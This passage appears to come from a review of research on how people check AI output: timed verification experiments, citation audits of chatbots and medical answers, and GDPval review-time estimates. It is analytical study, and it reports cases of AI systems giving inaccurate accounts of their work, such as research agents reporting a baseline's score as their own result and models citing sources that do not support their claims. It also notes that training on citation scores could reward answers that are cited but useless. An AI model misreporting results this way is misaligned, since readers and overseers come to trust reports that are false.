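In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' test on people, 60 online workers each judged whether four summaries matched the data, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate error, in which one reference was swapped for another whose value differed by no more than two. Workers earned a bonus for correct answers, and the researchers mention no time limit. The average decision took 1.98 minutes with links and 2.50 without, a 21% reduction. Workers were equally likely to spot errors either way. The researchers do not report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect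 summaries, so fewer false rejections could have offset a small rise in false acceptances.

The links probably didn't improve accuracy because workers without them could find the same cells in the table, though one commented that "it just took longer to find each piece of data". The links also covered only specific values, so a summary could describe a game wrongly even if every linked number was right. Workers still rated themselves about 5% more confident with the links.

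### Explanations and source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested giving checkers a written argument as well as passages to read. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written from Wikipedia to fool other players, so guessing was hard. One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw a short explanation and verdict that ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs. That version of ChatGPT, from the summer of 2023, judged about 78% of the claims correctly.

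Overall, workers who read the explanations were right 74% of the time and took 1.01 minutes per claim. Workers who read the passages were right 73% of the time but took 2.53 minutes, and workers with no help were right 59% of the time. These results differ between the claims that ChatGPT got right and those it got wrong.

| What workers saw | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
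|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read, and worse than chance. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Workers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that a politician had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed the claim.

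Si and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, and the worker had to choose. Workers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others, because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument in favour repeated the wrong ranking and the argument against gave the correct one, fifth, but readers had no means of telling which was right.

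The other remedy showed workers the passages and the explanation together. Compared with workers who saw only the passages, they took slightly longer (2.7 minutes per claim) and caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors (43% against 54%). With 16 people in each group, the difference in errors caught could be due to chance. Still, the experiment does not support the common assumption that adding sources to an explanation protects people when the explanation is wrong.

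The passages contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of the claims, and people who read them still misjudged almost half of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

### Claim-by-claim evidence for researchers

A newer test, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), used people who read papers for a living. Its interface breaks both an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them up, showing the reader which statements in the answer a paper supports, which lack support, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out. The comparison interface worked more like a commercial chatbot, in which clicking a sentence brings up the source passage.

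The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. They each did two editing tasks, one with each interface, and were advised to spend about 20 minutes per task. One task was to improve a 300-word AI draft that compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other was to improve a draft that defended one of the papers against critics. The researchers excluded anyone who knew the papers well.

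Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the ordinary interface, a statistically significant difference. But they edited the drafts no more heavily with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured the word-by-word similarity between each edited text and the original, where 1 means nothing changed, and the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without. Participants' confidence in the final text did not differ significantly, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

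The researchers suggest that people knew they should be more careful but had neither the time nor the energy to do so. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question, a long wait in a 20-minute task. The editing measure is a poor indicator of how carefully participants checked the drafts. A participant who corrected the only wrong figure in a draft would score close to 1, about the same as someone who had read nothing, while someone who rewrote sound paragraphs for style would look like a careful checker. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts or count the errors that remained after editing, so the experiment shows that claim-level evidence lowered trust, but not whether it improved the work.

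It also shows how hard such experiments are to run on experts. The researchers had to drop 12 of the 38 participants for rushing through without using the interface, entering gibberish or giving up because of the delays.

### Highlighted reasoning

To check written reasoning, a person has to follow its steps. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tried to make this easier with highlights. They prompted models to repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts wherever the step-by-step answer used them. The reader sees matching colours in the question and the answer.

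The researchers took 120 highlighted answers that language models had given to school arithmetic problems and reading comprehension questions, and made a copy of each without the highlights. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong. The 63 participants, all university students, saw either highlighted or plain answers. Each judged ten, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

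| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 s | 47.3 s |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The students with highlights were 24% faster and somewhat better at recognising right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 28% to 45%.

Nguyen and colleagues give examples that suggest why. In one, a passage about an American football game mentions three field goals in the last quarter. The model correctly highlighted two of them but overlooked the third and answered "two". In another, the model picked out the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights show which facts the model used, but they do not reveal facts it overlooked or check its arithmetic.

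When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect". The students with plain text were slower and probably ran out of time more often. The rule would then credit them with catching some wrong answers they had not judged and count against them on right answers, so it may exaggerate both differences.

Accuracy also varied widely between students, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the fall in errors caught is about 2.6 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. The gain on right answers is less than one standard error. This is fairly good evidence that highlights made students miss errors, but only weak evidence that they helped students recognise right answers.

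### How a low share of wrong answers hides the problem

Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong. Few people would use an AI with such a record, and the same rates of catching and accepting give a very different overall result when wrong answers are rare. If a share w of the answers is wrong, the checker's overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − w) × (share of right answers accepted) + w × (share of wrong answers caught).

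When w is 50%, students are right less often with highlights (69.7%) than with plain answers (75.5%). When w is 5%, they are right more often with highlights (83.0%) than with plain answers (78.5%), even though the students and the highlights are the same. The figures for 1,000 answers, rounded to whole numbers, show how the errors are distributed.

| Per 1,000 answers | 50% wrong, plain | 50% wrong, highlighted | 5% wrong, plain | 5% wrong, highlighted |
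|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 755 | 697 | 785 | 830 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 139 | 226 | 14 | 23 |
| Right answers rejected | 106 | 78 | 201 | 147 |

Highlights raise false acceptances by 63% in both cases. When 5% of answers are wrong, people accept 9 more wrong answers per thousand but reject 54 fewer correct ones. Measuring only time and overall accuracy would show that people were a quarter faster and more often right, but would miss the rise in false acceptances.

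People are more accurate overall with highlights than with plain text when fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same formula to the accuracy of five models on 17 benchmarks and estimated that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average. On a spatial reasoning test that the models often failed, they estimated that people would be less accurate with highlights than with plain text. Similarly, in the experiment by Si and colleagues, people are more accurate overall with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages when ChatGPT is wrong about fewer than roughly 30% of the claims. At any error rate, though, they miss more of the errors with the explanations.

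Whether highlights are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. In Lijo's break-even calculation, they save about 252 minutes of checking per 1,000 answers. That is 29 minutes for each extra wrong answer accepted when 5% of answers are wrong, and about 3 minutes when half are wrong. Both figures would be higher if they included the time saved on redoing rejected answers. On these numbers, highlights suit work in which the AI is rarely wrong and a missed error wastes less than about half an hour of someone's time, but they would be a bad choice for checking a medical dose.

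A low share of wrong answers also makes the harm hard to measure. Suppose a company repeated the experiment with the same 63 people and ten answers each, but drew the answers from a workload in which 5% were wrong. About 32 of the 630 verdicts would be on wrong answers, or 16 per group. One group would be expected to catch about 12 and the other about 9, a gap that chance could easily produce or erase. Experimenters therefore have good reason to use far more wrong answers than people meet in practice, and they should report the two kinds of accuracy separately.

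The 5% figures rest on the assumption that people catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. Feigh's comparison with airport screening suggests that they would catch a smaller share, with or without highlights, so the actual number of accepted errors could be higher in both columns.

### Interfaces that show one step at a time

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) went beyond highlights and changed the whole layout. They showed people the same solution to a school maths problem in one of four formats. These were plain text; text with colour-coded quantities and buttons that revealed one step at a time; steps laid out like lines of a computer program; and a graph in which each value was a box with arrows from the values it depended on. The last three formats were interactive and also kept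 the problem and a summary of its quantities in view beside the solution.

The 125 participants, all undergraduates, each checked ten solutions with no time limit. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong unit, a missing step or a miscalculation. Participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the step where it went wrong.

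| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text by a statistically significant margin on both measures of accuracy, but none differed significantly from it in time. People's times varied by about 40 seconds around averages of about a minute, so a saving of five to seven seconds could easily be due to chance.

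Zhou and colleagues call the 85.6% an error detection rate, but it is the share of correct verdicts across all ten solutions, including the one that was correct. Because the other nine were wrong, a participant who marked every solution as incorrect without reading any of them would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The rate of finding the wrong step is the better measure, because each solution had four to seven steps and a guess would rarely succeed. The graph raised that rate by 19 percentage points over plain text.

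Each participant saw only one correct solution, so the experiment measures false rejections poorly, and a format that made people suspicious of every step would have done well. Zhou and colleagues also report exactly the same overall test result for correct verdicts, for finding the wrong step and for time, which is almost certainly a copying error. Their comparisons between pairs of formats differ between measures and are more reliable.

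### Flaws that people overlook

A checker can also fail because some flaws are much harder to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined this with moral judgments, which have no answer key and on which readers have their own opinions. They showed each of 800 online workers one case, with a picture, a short description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound. In the rest, they removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

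| Reasoning | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% |
| With a missing step | 39.4% |

About three in five workers therefore did not flag the missing step. A reader can see a contradiction or an invention on the page, but has to know what should have been there to notice an omission. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have seen the gap and thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case not all of the 60% were failures. Omissions matter in practice because they were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six AI models wrote about the same kind of scenario.

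Workers who missed a flaw rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 3.23 from workers who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed a flaw rated it 1.99. Workers were also less likely to report errors when they agreed with the verdict, but the study cannot show whether agreement made them less careful or noticing a flaw made them disagree.

Tone also affected how often workers reported errors. The researchers rewrote the reasoning to sound hesitant, neutral or confident, and workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages must include sound reasoning, because they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw. Part of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms, and a confident tone may have made workers readier to accept both sound and flawed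 reasoning. The effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that workers also overlooked some real errors.

Park and colleagues gave the same task to AI checkers, which also struggled most with missing steps. When given a general request, the checkers found 31% of the missing steps and raised false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. When the prompt described the three kinds of flaw, they found 79% with the same rate of false alarms. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% but false alarms to 50%, so this change mostly made the checkers stricter.

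### Faster checking and better checking

These experiments suggest three questions to ask about any aid. One is where its content comes from. The links in SymGen lead to the data, and the passages in the experiment by Si and colleagues come from Wikipedia, so either can contradict the AI. ChatGPT's explanation and the highlighted facts come from the same model as the answer, so a fact the model overlooks will also be missing from the explanation and the highlights. In Fok and Weld's maze, a highlighted path helps someone check the answer because the walls are visible. In the football example, the highlights drew the reader's attention to facts that supported the answer and away from the one that contradicted it.

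The two experiments may also have differed in what had been stopping people from finding errors. The workers who checked basketball summaries could already find every number, so better links saved time without changing accuracy. In the maths solutions, a reader of plain text had to remember several intermediate values while looking for the wrong one. The graph put each value next to the values it came from, which turned one long check into several short ones. Zhou and colleagues offer this explanation, and it fits their result that people found the exact step containing the error more often. The experiment cannot separate the graph's effect from that of the colours, summary and buttons, because the graph came with all of them.

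It also matters whether the aid gives a verdict. Readers of ChatGPT's explanation could adopt its conclusion and move on. When they had to choose between two arguments, they caught more errors but were less accurate where ChatGPT had been right. The students who checked maths solutions could accept one with a click, but to reject one they also had to name the faulty step. This requirement applied to all four groups, so it doesn't explain why students did better with the graph than with plain text. It may have led students who suspected an error to look harder than the students who checked highlighted answers, who could reject one with a click.

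In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for guessing and higher the better they do this. For the highlighting experiment, d′ comes to about 1.4 with plain text and 1.1 with highlights, so the highlights, if anything, made the students slightly less discerning. The students also needed more evidence before rejecting a highlighted answer, which means the highlights made them more trusting. These values come from group averages and carry the uncertainty of the timeout rule, but they are enough to rule out that the students checked equally well in less time.

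The table sets the aids side by side. In each pair the figure without the aid comes first.

| Aid, and what it replaced | Time per item | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to data, for plain text (Torroba Hennigen and colleagues) | 150 s → 119 s | No separate figure | Unchanged |
| Explanation, for source passages (Si and colleagues) | 152 s → 61 s | 79% → 87% | 54% → 35% |
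| Highlights, for plain text (Nguyen and colleagues) | 62 s → 47 s | 79% → 84% | 72% → 55% |
| Graph, for plain text (Zhou and colleagues) | 65 s → 58 s, may be chance | Too few to measure | 66% → 85%, naming the step |

The two aids that lowered the share of errors caught saved a good deal of time, while the one that raised that share saved little or none. Four comparisons are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

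### What the experiments leave untested

Most of the reasoning in these tests was easy. An undergraduate can solve a school maths problem in about a minute, roughly as long as the participants took to check one, so some of them may have solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Readers cannot do that when an output is beyond their own ability. A step-by-step layout could then be more useful, because they have no other way to check the answer, or less useful, because they cannot judge the individual steps. Current models rarely get school arithmetic wrong, so people now mostly need to catch other kinds of errors.

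The source of the errors may matter even more. Torroba Hennigen, Zhou, Park and their colleagues all used seeded errors. Si and Nguyen and their colleagues used mistakes that models had really made, and theirs are the two experiments in which an aid lowered the share of errors caught. The tasks and aids also differed, so this may be a coincidence, but there is a plausible explanation. When experimenters plant an error in a sound solution, the rest of the solution stays intact, and the graph accurately shows one bad step among good ones. When a model makes its own mistake, the same misunderstanding can shape both the answer and the aid, so the two are consistent with each other. Testing the graph format on a model's natural errors would show whether the large gain persists.

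Sessions were short, from a single item to 20 claims, and missed errors harmed nobody. The experiments therefore cannot show how people check reports as a routine part of their work, whether they learn which aids to distrust, or how much more carefully they work when they are accountable for the result. Some participants had no time limit and others had two minutes, while researchers who train models to write easily checked solutions have given their human judges only 45 seconds. In every test with links or passages, the evidence came from a fixed table, encyclopedia or set of papers. Everyday AI products can cite pages that do not support the claim at all, and none of these participants had to check for that.

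The participants were mostly online workers and students. The exceptions were the NASA researchers who used PaperTrail, but they worked on papers they did not know, and nobody scored their drafts for errors. None of the six experiments both timed specialists checking work in their own field and counted the errors they missed.

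## Audits of whether AI citations support their claims

Everyday AI products pick their own sources, and citation audits measure how often those sources support the text. Audits show how many errors there are to find, which is an input to Lijo's model, and whether a citation saves work or only appears to. Unlike timed experiments, they don't measure how long readers take or which errors readers miss. A bad citation can be worse than none, because a reader who opens a page that lacks the evidence has lost time and still has to look elsewhere.

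### Citation recall and precision

An auditor splits an answer into claims, opens the sources cited for each one, and judges whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned these judgments into two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

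Liu and colleagues counted each sentence as one claim and wanted a source even for obvious statements, since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They counted a citation that supported only part of a claim towards precision if the claim's sources together supported all of it but no single source did.

Suppose an answer makes five claims and cites four sources, A to D.

| Claim | What each cited source supports | Claim fully supported? | Citations that count |
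|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | A: one half; B: the other half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | C: all of it; D: nothing | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | B: part of it | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | No source cited | No | None to count |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. The reader has to find evidence for claims 4 and 5 because of the low recall, and checks pages like D unnecessarily because of the low precision. An answer that cited every page on the internet for every claim would have high recall, but its citations would be useless.

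Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, asks separately whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits what the reader intends to do. Most audits address only the first two questions. A real page can support a claim about a drug and still be out of date or describe a different group of patients.

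### Search engines and medical answers

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search products that answered in prose with citations. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Trained online workers judged the answers.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
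| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (the citation precision). The product with the highest precision was rated least useful, and the one with the lowest precision was rated most useful. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some products copied more closely from their sources. When they asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, which the citations supported but which did not answer the question. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, and all four have changed a great deal since.

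The workers took about four minutes per answer with citations, including rating its fluency and usefulness. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, evaluating and fact-checking the AI answers for medical evidence reviews took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one dataset and 15 to 60 in another. Three of the four models in that study gave no citations even on request, but the tasks differ too much for the difference in time to show how much time citations save.

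Checking thousands of answers at four minutes each takes a long time, so later auditors have mostly used AI judges. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, which automates the whole audit. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on two medical reference sites and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered them with sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the answer. A statement passed if any one source supported it, even if that source wasn't attached to the statement, so the test is more lenient than the rule for recall.

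| Model | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers supported throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Search almost eliminated dead links, which a reader notices at once, but left many statements unsupported. These statements were concentrated in some of the answers. GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer, and if each had an independent 69% chance of support, only about one answer in ten would have been fully supported, fewer than actually were. Over a fifth of its answers gave no sources. If those answers were as long as the others, sources supported roughly 87% of the statements in the rest. The other 13% or so were harder for a reader to catch than missing sources.

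Three doctors judged 284 of the statement-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors on 81% to 88% of them, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. Doctors also checked 110 of the search version's statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models and found similar results for GPT-4o with web search. About 30% of the model's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

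### Why a quote is easier to check than a link

A reader checking a citation can stop at the first passage that supports the claim, but has to look through the whole source to conclude that it doesn't support the claim. Unsupported claims therefore take the longest to check when the citation points to a whole document. The American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on high blood pressure, for example, is 105 journal pages long.

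If the answer gives an exact quote that a program can match to the source, the person only has to compare a short claim with a short quote, and can see within seconds if the quote lacks a detail in the claim. This fits the SymGen experiment, in which links to the exact table cell cut checking time by about a fifth.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether current models can supply such quotes. They used an AI to help write 222 clinical questions from four heart and diabetes guidelines, and gave 14 models the same relevant sections for each question. The models had to attach an exact quote to every claim. A program checked the wording of the quotes, and an AI judge that saw only the question, the claim and its quotes decided whether the quotes supported every point in the claim.

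| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims the quotes fully support | Including claims with evidence found elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the larger models quoted accurately, but their quotes often left out part of what the claim said. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quote gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. Contradictions were very rare. When an AI searched the sections the models had read, it found the missing evidence for most of the claims with incomplete quotes, as the last column shows. The guidelines therefore supported most of Claude Opus 5's claims, but it had quoted too little of the text.

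A partial quote leaves the reader only one missing detail to find, but finding it may still mean opening the guideline. Longer sentences had less support, though this explained only part of the gap between models. Most models improved when the prompt explicitly asked for quotes covering every point. The judge's verdicts agreed with those of two of the researchers about as well as the two agreed with each other. The questions were a favourable test because the guidelines contained the answers, and nobody timed readers using the quotes.

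An exact quote can also mislead by leaving out context. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Publications have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than a fifth of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. The quote "addiction is rare" would still have passed a check against the letter's text.

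### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Exact locations matter even more for numbers, because the same digits can appear in many places. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. They searched the agents' public files for the origin of each number. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers, of which 211 were results rather than settings, and traced 158 of those to the right result. Of the other 53, only 6 were missing from the files, while 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline the method was meant to beat.

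The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for the reported number. This check accepted 95% of the untraceable claims in the papers the researchers used during development, and about 87% in papers they set aside until they had finalized their rules. The 87% is rough because it rests on only 14 claims, but a larger test gave a similar result. When the researchers changed the last digits of real figures to make them wrong, 88% of the altered figures still matched a number in the files. The files held so many numbers that a match was very weak evidence for a claim.

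Their own program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the value in the file, and checks that slightly altered numbers match less well. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were right. But it could certify only about 23% of results in a typical paper, and more than half of the results it didn't certify in the held-out papers were traceable too. A person would still have to check three-quarters of the numbers, most of which would be fine.

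Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable results but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, compared with 7 for the program. All 19 were real figures from the wrong place. People overlook these errors too. When one annotator relabelled 20 claims without seeing the earlier labels, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source".

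### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. The researchers looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda. They asked each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation.

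The model's decision whether to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document, which is a shallow cue. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the components involved by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on its answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes.

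If larger models work the same way, they would tend to cite pages about the right subject whether or not those pages contain the specific fact. This is speculative because van Dort and Heuss studied one small model, mainly with single-sentence documents, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they could not measure how far the two processes overlap. Faithfulness matters more to readers who skip checking because a citation is there than to someone checking a single claim, who can use a supporting page as evidence even if the model never relied on it.

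### How much readers check

Readers may open very few sources, whereas auditors open every one. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers who review papers for conferences and had recently published at a leading conference on AI or human-computer interaction. When asked what made it hard to check whether citations support the claims in a manuscript, 178 named lack of time, 128 said it was difficult to find the exact passage, and 82 said they could not always get access to the cited paper. The most requested tool, named by 72 people, was one that would locate the passage.

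Some of 12 other reviewers said in interviews that they checked the citations behind a paper's main claims and skipped the background ones. One said that perhaps three to five of a paper's hundred citations were truly important. If five of a hundred citations were wrong, someone who checked five at random would find no error 77% of the time. Checking the important ones is a better use of time, but it leaves any errors in the rest undetected.

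The survey covers manuscripts under review, not AI answers, and relies on self-reports. Only 3% to 4% of invitees completed it, and those who care about citations may have been more likely to reply. Reviewers are trained readers who are expected to be critical, so people using a chatbot at work probably check citations less.

### Whether automated scores can replace human checking

Programs can test every link and match every quote, but judging whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. How accurate an AI judge needs to be depends on how common unsupported claims are. If a judge is right about 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones, most of the claims it flags will actually be supported when fewer than 10% of all claims are unsupported.

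| Per 1,000 claims | 300 unsupported | 50 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Supported claims flagged by mistake | 70 | 95 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 30 | 5 |
| Share of claims the judge reports as unsupported | 34% | 14% |

The judge's score is close to the truth for a product as unreliable as those in the early audits. For a much better product, the score is almost three times too high, and a comparison between two good products would mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. The judge would still be useful for choosing which claims a person should check. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, a person could check only the 140 that the judge flagged, and would miss only five unsupported claims if they made no mistakes themselves.

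Real judges may not reach 90%. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 14,274 pairs of biomedical claims and articles, and the leading ones were right 72% to 74% of the time on average. Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, because experts disagree about whether an article supports a claim. When three annotators with biomedical training judged 100 pairs as supporting, contradicting or neither, each matched the verdict they later agreed on in 73 to 78 cases. Judges also do worse on some errors than others. In the study of research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 40% of the misattributed numbers. At that rate, a judge would miss 20 of the 50 unsupported claims instead of five.

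Citation scores also don't measure the time a reader spends checking sources. A link to a 105-page guideline counts the same toward recall and precision as a link to the right paragraph. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by copying text word for word from known sources, as a search engine does. Training a model only to raise its citation score could therefore produce answers like Bing Chat's on evolution, accurately cited but of little use to the person who asked.

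## Trials that time whole jobs, including review

Timed checking experiments and citation audits each cover only part of a job. To find out whether AI saves time overall, researchers time people from when they receive a task until they hand over the result, with and without AI. With AI, this time includes writing the request, waiting for the draft, checking it and fixing it, so a tool that only moves work from writing to checking shows no saving.

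Researchers assign the AI at random because people would otherwise use it where they expect it to help. In some trials they randomize each task, so that everyone works both with and without AI, and in others they keep each person in one group throughout. The fraction of time saved is 1 minus the average time with AI divided by the average time without it. To measure escaped errors as well, someone has to examine the finished work done with and without AI.

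### Review time in GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, supplies a figure for how long experts take to review AI work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and each requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time an expert would save on 220 of the tasks by letting a model try first. They did not run a trial in which experts worked this way. The estimate combines four numbers, given here for GPT-5.

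| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Time an expert takes to do the task unaided | 404 min |
| R | Time an expert takes to review a draft | 109 min |
| M | Time the model takes to write a draft | About 4.5 min |
| w | Share of drafts that graders rated better than a human expert's work | 39% |

In the simplest version, the expert reviews one draft, keeps it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task from scratch. The average time is

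M + R + (1 − w) × H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times faster than 404 minutes. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, the average time is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, and the speedup is 1.39 times.

OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, which Lijo quotes, gave the speedup as "roughly 100x". That figure is close to H/M, which is 90 for GPT-5, and it counts only the time the model takes to write. Even if every draft were good enough, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes per task, so the maximum speedup when every output is reviewed is about 3.6 times. Instant drafts would raise that maximum only to 3.7.

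The ranking of models by writing speed is the reverse of their ranking by time saved.

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

An expert who used GPT-4o would have lost time, because they would have had to redo most of the jobs after reviewing its drafts. With these review times, trying the model first saves time only if the share of drafts that are good enough exceeds (M + R)/H, or about 28%.

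These figures stop at GPT-5, but the formula can also be used to estimate the speedup from a stronger model. If review time stayed the same, the expert would work 2.1 times faster with a model whose drafts passed 80% of the time, and 3.0 times faster if 95% passed. Above 95%, almost all the expert's remaining time would be spent on review.

The 109 minutes is a rough estimate of checking time. OpenAI's software recorded how long experts took the first time they graded a task, when they had to read the request and reference files and rank at least two unlabelled pieces of work. Someone who had set the task would know the background and have only one draft to read. If that halved the review time, the cap would be nearly 7. But graders only had to decide which piece was better, which may take less time than finding every error. The formula also assumes that reviewers never pass a bad draft.

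The assumption that an expert redoes every losing draft is harsh. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They thought 23% were better than the human version, and most of the others were usable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the speedup for one try would be roughly 2.2 times.

Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time an expert spends writing the request. GDPval's requests give the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length. The experts themselves reported the 404 minutes for unaided work, though other professionals checked the reports, and that figure doesn't include time for a colleague to review the work.

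### METR's developer trial

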